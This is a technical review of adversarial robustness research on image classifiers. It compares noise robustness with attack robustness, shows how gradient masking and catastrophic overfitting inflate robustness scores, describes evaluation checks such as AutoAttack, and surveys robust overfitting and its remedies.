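In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that errors under noise and errors under attack are two signs of the same weakness. They start from the linear formula, but use it to calculate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate μ under noise:

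distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose a linear model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.1. The nearest misclassified input is then 0.23 away from the original picture, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

To test this on neural networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified each picture 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most test pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction, both in networks with ordinary training and in networks trained on noise. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter.

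Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem that holds for every classifier, however curved its boundary. If at least 1% of a picture's noisy copies are misclassified at σ = 0.1, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Frequent errors under noise therefore guarantee that many noisy copies are easy to attack. Rare errors don't guarantee that attacks are hard, because a thin spike of misclassified points could still reach close to a picture. The theorem also applies only to the noisy copies, not to the original picture.

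Adversarial robustness also depends on how we measure the size of an attack. Ford's formula gives a straight-line distance, which is 0.30 for both of the linear models with 99.87% noise stability, so they are equally robust by that measure. The model that uses 16 inputs and the one that uses all 3,072 differ in robustness only under a per-pixel budget.

Developers can use a classifier's noise stability to guarantee robustness to small changes, but the guarantee covers a modified classifier, not the original, which labels each input only once. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this method, randomised smoothing, in which the modified classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. With two classes, if a share p of the noisy copies get that answer, no change to the input shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter it, where σ is the standard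 deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For p = 99.87% and σ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.30. An attack that changes all 3,072 numbers in the input by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Why Laugros and colleagues call them independent

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, then tested the networks on ten ordinary disturbances, including noise, blur, loss of contrast, rotation and partly hidden objects. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on the disturbed pictures by its accuracy on the originals.

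Adversarial training left the average score over the ten disturbances almost unchanged, so they called the two kinds of robustness independent. Yet the results for individual disturbances closely resemble Ford's. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training in both studies, using the PGD-trained network for Laugros and colleagues:

| Disturbance | Accuracy in Ford and colleagues | Score in Laugros and colleagues |
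|---|---|---|
| Noise | 58.5% → 77.8% | 0.81 → 0.95 |
| Blur | 74.6% → 81.8% | 0.78 → 0.94 |
| Contrast | 92.2% → 77.0% | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Brightness | 94.0% → 87.1% | 0.94 → 0.87 |
| Average of all disturbances | 76.3% → 80.9% | 0.85 → 0.85 |

In both studies, adversarial training helped with noise and blur but hurt performance when contrast or brightness changed. The accuracy of Ford's network also fell in fog, from 90.4% to 72.7%.

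The averages differ largely because they include different disturbances. Noise and blur make up eight of the fifteen disturbances in Ford's average but only two of the ten in Laugros's. If they had made up a fifth of Ford's average too, its gain of 4.6 points would have been a loss of about 0.4. Laugros and colleagues had good reason to balance their list, since networks that resist one kind of noise usually resist the others. But an unchanged average doesn't mean that adversarial robustness and robustness to common disturbances are independent. In their own results, adversarial training strongly improves robustness to Gaussian noise.

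They also tested the opposite direction by training a network on all ten disturbances. Its average score rose from 0.85 to 0.97 and its score under Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.96, but its score under a PGD attack went only from 0.00 to 0.01. However, Ford and colleagues report that training on noise moderately improves adversarial robustness.

Both results are possible if training on noise moves the boundary farther away, but not far enough to stop a strong attack. In the linear model that uses all 3,072 inputs, doubling the distance from 0.3 to 0.6 stops an attack with a budget of 2/255, but not one with a budget of 8/255, which moves the score by 1.74. Laugros and colleagues drew their budgets at random from a range equivalent to about 1/255 to 13/255, so many of their attacks were strong.

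### Adversarial training usually helps with noise, but not the reverse

Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same one-sided relationship in 2014. They attacked MNIST networks with a single gradient step that changed each pixel by at most 0.25. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked pictures. Training on random changes of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on attacked pictures cut the error rate to 17.9%. They explain that random noise has an average effect of zero on the score, so it often doesn't make the training pictures any harder to classify.

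Later researchers tried to make better use of random changes. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue that protecting a model against every possible change is too conservative and reduces accuracy too much. They aim for probabilistic robustness, where a model withstands most random changes but not necessarily all. Their method samples several random changes to each training picture and trains mainly on those with the highest loss.

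In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 models. These are some of their results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where the radius is the largest random change to each colour value:

| Training method | Accuracy | Right answers that survive noise, radius 0.03 | Right answers that survive noise, radius 0.12 | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
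| Random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | about 0% |
| Robey's method | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | about 0% |
| PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 44.01% |

AT-PR is a hybrid that searches for the attacked pictures surrounded by the widest regions of wrong answers. AT-PR and PGD training did best under noise, even though training on random noise prepares a network for exactly that test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually brings robustness to noise "for free", while training on noise brings almost no robustness to attack. They cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods that target noise. Their table shows one reason to keep such methods, though, since training on noise lowered accuracy by less than one point and PGD training lowered it by eleven.

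The noise radius also matters for tracking a model. Ordinary training and PGD training are only two points apart at a radius of 0.03, but almost 48 points apart at 0.12.

The linear model helps explain why the benefit is mostly one-way. If a classifier uses all 3,072 inputs, an example must be more than 1.74 from the boundary to withstand an attack with a budget of 8/255, and at that distance noise with σ = 0.1 will almost never flip the prediction. If the classifier uses only 16 inputs, a distance just above 0.13 is enough to withstand the same attack, but noise stability there is only about 90%. Adversarial training therefore guarantees less noise stability if it also makes the model rely on only a few inputs.

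Adversarial training can make a model less accurate under noise. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network was 78.2% accurate on images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3), compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When they turned random pixels black or white instead, the adversarially trained network was 27.5% accurate and the ordinary one 81.4%.

They attribute this to the network learning to round each pixel to black or white, which works on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are already one or the other. If the network rounds at 0.5, an attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 has no effect on a fully black or white one. Gaussian noise has no such limit, and with σ = 0.3 it pushes about one pixel in twenty across the threshold. Rounding therefore makes the network robust to changes that are small at every pixel, but not to changes in general.

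Even among adversarially trained models, the two scores can move in opposite directions. Of the six standard adversarial methods in PRBench, the one with the lowest robust accuracy (44.77%) had the second-highest score under noise at radius 0.12. The contrast is much larger in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), which generates attacked training pictures with a noisy search. The search has no fixed budget but incurs a penalty for moving far from the original picture.

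Their method raised a ResNet18's score under noise at scale 0.2 from 77.03% with PGD training to 80.62%. Robust accuracy under PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. They attribute this trade-off to a rule that gives less weight to the most extreme attacked images.

Most of the trade-off between noise and PGD accuracy must come from the new way of generating attacked pictures, not from the weighting. In the paper's ablation, the network scored 79.81% under noise and 32.15% under PGD without the weighting, almost the same as with it. The weighting multiplies each picture's influence by e^(−β · loss), with a suggested β of 0.001, so a picture whose loss is 10 higher than another's counts only 1% less. The new attacked pictures involve a penalty on straight-line distance, which may teach the network to keep the boundary far away. That matters for noise,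 but the network may not learn to rely on fewer pixels, which would help against a per-pixel attack.

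## Can a weak attack create a false trend?

A weak attack can make a model look more robust as training goes on, even if the model is no harder to fool. If the attack works less well on later checkpoints than on earlier ones, the adversarial-robustness score rises.

The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are too small, noisy or misleading for an attack to use. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) notes that developers can cause this without knowing it.

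### How a confident model stops an attack

A classifier first computes a raw score z for each class and then turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of class i is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is −ln p for the right class. With only two classes, the gradient that PGD follows is

gradient of the loss = p_wrong × (gradient of z_wrong − gradient of z_right)

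The part in brackets gives the useful direction, in which the wrong class gains on the right one. The probability p_wrong changes only the gradient's length. Since PGD uses only the sign of each entry, the model's confidence wouldn't matter if computers had perfect precision. In practice, the attack can fail as follows:

1. Training goes on lowering the loss on pictures that the model already classifies correctly, by increasing the right class's lead in raw score.
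2. The probability of the wrong class shrinks roughly as e^(−lead). A lead of 25 makes it about 10⁻¹¹, and a lead of 100 makes it about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.
3. The common 32-bit number format loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and the computer may store such a small number as zero.
4. The whole gradient is then zero. The sign of zero is also zero, so PGD leaves every pixel where it was.
5. The evaluator counts the unchanged picture as one that survived the attack.

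Suppose all the raw scores grow fivefold between two checkpoints, so the top score's typical lead goes from 25 to 125. The model still gives the same answer to every input, so its true robustness is unchanged. But PGD may work on the first checkpoint and have no effect on the second, and measured robust accuracy could jump from 0% to 100%.

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They also took a defended CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and divided its raw scores by 10, 100 and 1,000. PGD had been ineffective against this network, but rescaling alone made its robustness estimate much more accurate. Without rescaling, an improved PGD with the usual loss left the network 79.67% accurate, while AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

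### Saturated networks and ballot papers

*Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) gave an early demonstration of the problem. It responded to a claim that networks resist attack if they are trained to saturate their internal signals. A sigmoid, for example, is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It saturates when its output is so close to 0 or 1 that the curve is almost flat.

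A three-layer sigmoid network trained with a penalty that encouraged saturation seemed to resist the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. FGSM cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 98% to 2.5%, but the saturated network's only from 97.2% to 96.6%. However, for 97.9% of the images, every entry in the saturated network's gradient was exactly zero, so the attack didn't change them at all.

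Brendel and Bethge repaired the attack by making the sigmoids less steep, which barely changed the network's outputs but gave a usable gradient. They computed the attack on this modified network and applied it to the original, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. A similar repair worked on a saturated network with ReLUs, where accuracy under attack fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. They didn't have the code behind the original claim, so they couldn't be certain that the repaired attack would also work on the networks in that claim.

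Their network needed a special penalty to saturate, but ordinary training can mask gradients when the task is easy. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. None of the classifiers had any defence, yet for one ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, PGD's first gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 ordinary bubbles they tested. They also worked through two similar-looking marks by hand and found that the gradient vanished when the right class led by 98, and was tiny but not zero when it led by 37.

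Models usually grow more confident during ordinary training, so this kind of masking tends to make later checkpoints look more robust than they are. It could hide a real decline in robustness, but it is unlikely to explain a measured decline, such as the one Li and colleagues found during fine-tuning. A late rise in PGD accuracy under ordinary training is more suspect and needs checking with a different attack.

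### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradients can also be a poor guide for an attack when they are large, as happens in some adversarial training. Training on PGD attacks takes more compute as the number of attack steps grows, so some developers use FGSM instead. Training with FGSM is prone to catastrophic overfitting, which *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes as a sudden drop in PGD accuracy to 0% on the training data. Robustness typically rises over the first epochs and then vanishes within a few iterations, according to *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022).

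*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a weak attack, FGSM, creating a false trend on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy suddenly rose under FGSM and fell under ten-step PGD. A developer who plotted only the FGSM score would have seen a big improvement just as the model lost its robustness. The timing varies, and in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) the collapse came around epoch 30 with one FGSM-based method and around epoch 180 with another.

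To see how FGSM fails, Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient's direction. In networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply near the original image and then quickly fell. Suppose the model is wrong only for changes between 1/255 and 5/255 in this direction. FGSM with a single step of 8/255 would miss these errors, but PGD with steps of 2/255 would find one on its first step.

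In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) compared FGSM and PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 network as it was trained with FGSM. Both attacks raised the loss by similar amounts after 4,000 updates, but after 60,000, PGD raised it far more than FGSM did. A network trained this way was 94.04% accurate on ordinary test images, 98.54% accurate under FGSM and 0.01% accurate under PGD.

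An attack that makes a classifier more accurate is not working as an attack. FGSM uses the true label to compute how to change each input, so the change probably contains a clue to the label that the network has learned to use.

Adding noise to the one-step attacks during training makes catastrophic overfitting less likely, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that this fails at larger budgets. Using enough attack steps prevents catastrophic overfitting, but other forms of gradient masking can remain. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES, an adversarial training method that normally uses several attack steps, sometimes produced networks with far higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack, and traced the gap to gradient masking. Small batches, high learning rates and more classes made this more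 likely.

### Different scores for networks with no robustness

Gomes compared networks under several attacks. The table gives their accuracy on training pictures, with a budget of 8/255:

| How the network was trained | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 20 epochs | 100% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, 100 epochs | 100% | 44.5% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM, with catastrophic overfitting | 95.0% | 96.5% | 0% | 0% |
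| FGSM, without catastrophic overfitting | 94.5% | 77.5% | 69.5% | 62.5% |
| PGD | 91.5% | 75.5% | 67.0% | 61.0% |

The network with catastrophic overfitting has the highest FGSM score of the five but no robustness to PGD. The same is true on test pictures, where it scored 73.0% under FGSM and 0% under both PGD and AutoAttack. The PGD-trained network scored 35.0% under FGSM and 27.5% under AutoAttack on test pictures, much lower than on training pictures.

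The two ordinary networks seem to show a false trend without any adversarial training. The one trained for five times as many epochs scored 44.5% under FGSM, compared with 6.5% for the other, but both scored zero under PGD. Gomes lists no other difference between them, but there probably was one. Test accuracy was 97.5% for the longer-trained network and 81.5% for the other, and longer training alone is unlikely to add 16 points when both networks classified every training picture correctly. The longer-trained network may, for example, have also been trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the pictures. Isolating the effect of training length would require testing successive checkpoints from a single run.

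The average gradient on training pictures was several times larger in the 100-epoch network, so a shrinking gradient doesn't explain its higher FGSM score either. The difference was in the gradient's direction. Gomes measured how closely the FGSM change matched the PGD change, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The match was 0.29 in the 20-epoch network and only 0.06 in the 100-epoch one, so a single step was much less useful for finding errors in the 100-epoch network.

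### How to tell whether an attack is failing

The simplest check is to run the attack for more steps. If the score keeps dropping, the shorter attack was too weak. Going from one step to ten exposes catastrophic overfitting at once. But extra steps don't help when the gradient is zero, because the attack never moves. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss tends to level off after a few steps, often below the value a better search can reach, so a score that has stopped falling doesn't prove that the attack found the worst change. Step size matters too. In the federated study by Pejo, the steps were slightly too small for the attack to use its full budget.

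Evaluators can also check an attack by raising the budget. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one permits, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. Mahmood and colleagues trained another ResNet-20 on a harder set of ballot marks, and its accuracy under attack was 16.8% at 4/255, 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. That rise proved the attack was failing. When they replaced the usual loss with one based directly on the model's raw scores, accuracy was 0% at all three budgets.

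At the maximum budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the picture entirely, so almost any classifier should score 0%. The ResNet-20 trained on easy bubbles still scored 100% when the attack used the usual loss, and 0% when it used the new one. At 8/255, it scored 100% with both. An attack that fails this check is broken, but the score it gives at a small budget may still happen to be right.

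A gradient-free attack avoids the problem because it uses only the model's outputs. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes and keeps those that help. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists a gradient-free attack beating PGD among the signs that PGD is failing. Croce and Hein tested one defended network that was 89.48% accurate under their improved PGD with the usual loss, but only 35.82% accurate under Square Attack. That gap exposed the masking, but Square Attack still overestimated robustness by about 36 points, since accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%. If a gradient-free attack does worse than PGD, that is only weak evidence that PGD is working, because random search is usually weaker than a working gradient attack.

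A network can pass both the budget check and the gradient-free check with a badly inflated score. In Gomes's tests, a network trained with feature scattering was 67.5% accurate on test pictures under PGD at 8/255. PGD with no budget limit lowered its accuracy to 0%, as it should, and a gradient-free attack at 8/255 gave 67.0%, almost the same as PGD at that budget. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 39.0%.

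### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point found so far. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth is Square Attack.

One version of Auto-PGD uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a targeted form of a loss that Croce and Hein designed to resist masking:

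loss = −(z_right − z_best wrong) / (z_highest − z_third highest)

Multiplying every raw score by five multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by five, so the loss stays the same. Scaling up the scores makes the model more confident, but that alone doesn't weaken this attack.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with AutoAttack. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten points lower. They also compared each attack with the best one on the same model. The largest gap was less than 12 points for Auto-PGD with the new loss, 70 for Square Attack, and 89 for Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss.

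The new loss needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work on a two-class model such as a film-review classifier. Mahmood and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the numerator of the loss.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) cites earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of several models. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports two defences whose accuracy fell further under gradient-free attacks than under AutoAttack. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) warns that the usual signs of gradient masking are not a complete list. Passing every check therefore makes a high score more believable but doesn't prove that the model is robust.

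### Evaluation methods since 2025

*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with its own testing software, calls the state of reliable robustness evaluation "contested and evolving". *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats established advice to use varied attacks, adapt them to the model and check that they have converged. Its experiments used AutoAttack at several budgets on 1,024 images.

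Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to repair the gradient itself in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They rescale the raw scores before each gradient calculation so that the top class always leads the second by a chosen amount, t. With two classes and t = 1, the wrong class gets a probability of 0.27 however confident the original model was. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, while the new one uses a value derived to minimise rounding errors. The new version outperformed four other losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

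This should remove false trends that come only from the model's growing confidence. It wouldn't make FGSM reliable after catastrophic overfitting, because the gradient is then large enough but points to a peak that a single step overshoots.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic indicators that an attack's search has gone wrong. To check for a weak attack, Gomes recommends measuring how well the directions of FGSM and PGD agree, which takes much less compute than running AutoAttack.

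Such measures can't replace the robustness score, though. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks had substantially different robust accuracies, but their loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the two networks better.

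Gomes's own figures also show that poor agreement between FGSM and PGD doesn't indicate how far the FGSM score is from the truth, though it is a reason to distrust that score. On training images, the two attacks agreed about equally poorly for the 100-epoch ordinary network (0.06) and the network with catastrophic overfitting (0.07), but accuracy under FGSM was 44.5% for the first and 96.5% for the second.

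## Does training against attacks prevent the decline?

Adversarial training makes a network much harder to attack, but it doesn't stop robustness from declining. If training goes on long enough, the network usually becomes less robust on new pictures while still becoming more robust on its training pictures. Stopping early avoids most of this loss, and newer methods that soften the training labels do a few points better.

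### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low loss on the training pictures as they are. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within the budget:

minimise over θ: Σ max L( x + δ, y ), where the maximum covers every change δ within ε

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the training program uses an attack such as PGD to approximate it. For each batch of pictures, it does the following:

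1. Run PGD against the current network, typically with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, keeping their original labels.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.

Each update changes the network, so the next batch needs a fresh attack. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

TRADES adds the ordinary loss on the original picture to a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's predicted probabilities. A multiplier on the penalty sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

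Both methods reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, the most robust models were 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate than the median ordinary model.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures for 200 epochs. Following a common schedule, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust accuracy on the test pictures reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training pictures kept going down. They named this pattern robust overfitting.

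Over the same epochs, ordinary test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%, while conditional robustness fell from 66% to 56%. A developer who chose a checkpoint by ordinary accuracy would have picked one of the less robust ones. At least 8.2% of the test pictures must have withstood the attack at the peak but not at the end.

Rice and colleagues found the same decline on other datasets. The table compares the most robust checkpoint with the average of the last five epochs:

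| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% → 54.4% | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% → 48.6% | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% → 21.4% | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% → 14.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% |

ImageNet is the exception, since ordinary accuracy fell there too. The ImageNet test continued the training of a published network that had already been through adversarial training. The network's ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points over the last five epochs, so part of the drop may come from unstable training.

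The decline doesn't depend on a sudden cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues lowered the rate more gradually on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy still fell, but more smoothly and from a lower peak. On SVHN, where they used a starting rate one-tenth as high, the fall began before any cut. The network seems to start overfitting once its updates are small enough.

In ordinary training, robustness can fall because the loss doesn't measure performance under attack. Adversarial training uses only attacked pictures to compute the loss. The network keeps improving on attacked training pictures, but the improvement stops carrying over to new ones. This robust overfitting appears only on pictures held out of training, whereas a stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting even on the training pictures. Networks trained with one-step FGSM attacks can show robust overfitting even when they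 avoid catastrophic overfitting. In one such run, robust accuracy fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between training methods. The TRADES paper had reported a robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) of 43.4%, generally seen as a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. But its published code stopped training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, when robust accuracy was close to its peak. When Rice and colleagues ran the code to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. The best checkpoint in their run had an error of 45.0% under the same version of PGD (44.1% under a slightly weaker one), so training to the end added 5.6 points.

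They then stopped plain PGD training early too. The resulting model's error was 42.3% under the attack the TRADES team had used, slightly lower than the published TRADES result. The apparent advantage of TRADES had come from stopping training early.

### What does the network learn after the peak?

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute the decline to the labels. A standard training label gives one class a probability of 100% and every other class 0%. Some pictures lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can make them ambiguous, but the network is still trained to assign 100% to one class. They argue that the network eventually fits such labels by memorising the individual pictures, which makes it less robust on others.

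In one experiment, every training picture had a random label, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising. TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training pictures, though plain PGD training failed to learn them. This shows that a network has enough capacity to memorise attacked pictures, but not that it does so when the labels are correct.

Robust overfitting did not occur with a small attack budget, which leaves fewer pictures ambiguous. Two networks trained separately also largely agreed on which pictures had the highest loss under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty comes mostly from the pictures rather than from chance variation in one training run.

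If certain pictures cause the decline, removing them should prevent it. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) tried removing them in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*. They scored each training picture by the share of epochs in which the network classified its attacked version correctly, and called the lowest-scoring pictures "low-quality". Many of these also look ambiguous to people.

On CIFAR-10, removing the lowest-scoring pictures from the training set eliminated robust overfitting once about 30% were gone for PGD training, or about 50% for TRADES. Robust overfitting generally persisted when pictures were removed at random. A smaller training set normally makes overfitting worse, so the improvement depends on which pictures remain.

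Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied much the same pictures in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They called them "hard examples" and identified them by counting how often a network misclassified each one during training. The timing of the changes in accuracy fits the memorisation account. When the learning rate was cut, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training pictures and to fall on the test pictures. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training pictures stayed the same.

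They also changed what happened to the 5,000 hardest pictures and compared the finished networks. They measured robust accuracy with A³, a strong attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack:

| The 5,000 hardest pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with correct labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Kept, with random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Replacing the correct labels on these pictures with random ones lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Robust accuracy was higher when the pictures were left out of training than with either set of labels. This is probably the best evidence for the memorisation account, because it separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the pictures.

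Another of their experiments is less convincing. A network trained without the 5,000 hardest pictures got 0% of them right under attack, while one trained with them got up to 100%. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, but they had selected these pictures because networks kept getting them wrong, which partly explains the very low score.

In ordinary training, hard pictures are almost as useful as easy ones. A network trained on only the 10,000 hardest reached 77.60% accuracy, compared with 78.46% for one trained on only the 10,000 easiest. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 8.68% on the hard set, below chance, and 39.56% on the easy set. Lee and colleagues suggest that hard pictures offer mainly non-robust features. That would explain why the scores diverge late in adversarial training, as fitting the hard pictures makes the network slightly more accurate and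 considerably less robust.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, explain the decline differently, through features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help a network tell cars and trucks from frogs, but they also raise the truck score on a picture of a car. Wei and colleagues argue that the network first learns such shared features and later drops them, because the target probability for "truck" on that picture is zero. The network then relies on features that belong to a single class, such as the shape of a car's roof, which they argue leaves it with fewer useful features under attack.

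To measure this, they calculated how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on attacked pictures, and compared the classes. The overlap between classes grew from epoch 70 to epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and had shrunk considerably by epoch 200. When they used knowledge distillation, in which a network learns partly from another network's predicted probabilities, the overlap hardly changed between the best checkpoint and the last.

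These measurements show that overlap and robustness fell together, but not that one caused the other. Distillation also makes the labels less confident, so the memorisation account explains its success equally well. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete. If wheels raised the car and truck scores by the same amount, they would leave the ratio between those two probabilities unchanged and lower the probabilities of the other eight classes. This would reduce the loss on a car, so training would not push the network to drop wheels. Wheels must raise the loss in some other way, perhaps because an attack turns them into stronger evidence for a truck. However, Wei and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that a larger attack budget makes the network more likely to drop shared features.

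The accounts based on memorised labels, low-quality pictures and hard examples are nearly the same explanation, differing mainly in whether the problem is the picture or its overconfident label. Lee and colleagues found that removing the hardest tenth of the pictures partway through training raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 52.56%, but keeping them and softening their labels raised it to 54.03%. The hard pictures are evidently still useful, which suggests that the problem is their labels.

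### Which remedies beat stopping early?

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out data, which for adversarial training is the one with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of a ResNet18. That checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

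The usual remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Two kinds of penalty on large parameters scored 44.8% and 47.0%, blanking out a patch of each training picture scored 51.2%, and blending pairs of pictures scored 50.9%. Only one method clearly beat early stopping, and it needed 500,000 extra pictures labeled by another network. Its best checkpoint scored 59.8%, but the score varied so much from epoch to epoch that the last five epochs averaged only 52.9%. A developer using this method would still have to choose the checkpoint carefully.

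Softer labels have since done better without extra pictures. Dong, Xu and colleagues used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training picture and penalises new predictions that stray far from it. With plain PGD training, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 47.74% and finished at 41.84%. With temporal ensembling, it peaked at 50.59% and finished at 49.62%, so the last checkpoint beat the best one from plain training by almost two points. Ordinary accuracy fell by about one point.

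Lee and colleagues soften each label according to the picture's difficulty. They scale the number of mistakes that the network made on each picture in the first 90 epochs to a difficulty s between 0 and 1, and then set

probability of the labelled class = 1 − (1 − λ) · s

For CIFAR-10, λ is 0.5. The easiest picture keeps a label of 100%, one of middling difficulty gets 75%, and the hardest gets 50%, with the rest divided equally among the other nine classes. They compared this with earlier remedies on CIFAR-10, again using A³:

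| Added to PGD training | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.80% | – |
| Temporal ensembling | 52.84% | 1.0 |
| Self-adaptive training, which also uses past predictions as labels | 52.94% | 1.1 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 53.49% | 1.7 |
| Difficulty-based softening | 53.98% | 2.2 |
| Difficulty-based softening and weight averaging | 55.91% | 4.1 |

Weight averaging takes the mean of the network's parameters over many points in training. The 51.80% baseline appears to come from a run that ended ten epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, and it is well above the 46.07% at the end of training in the label experiment. The gains are therefore measured roughly against early stopping, not against a badly overfitted network.

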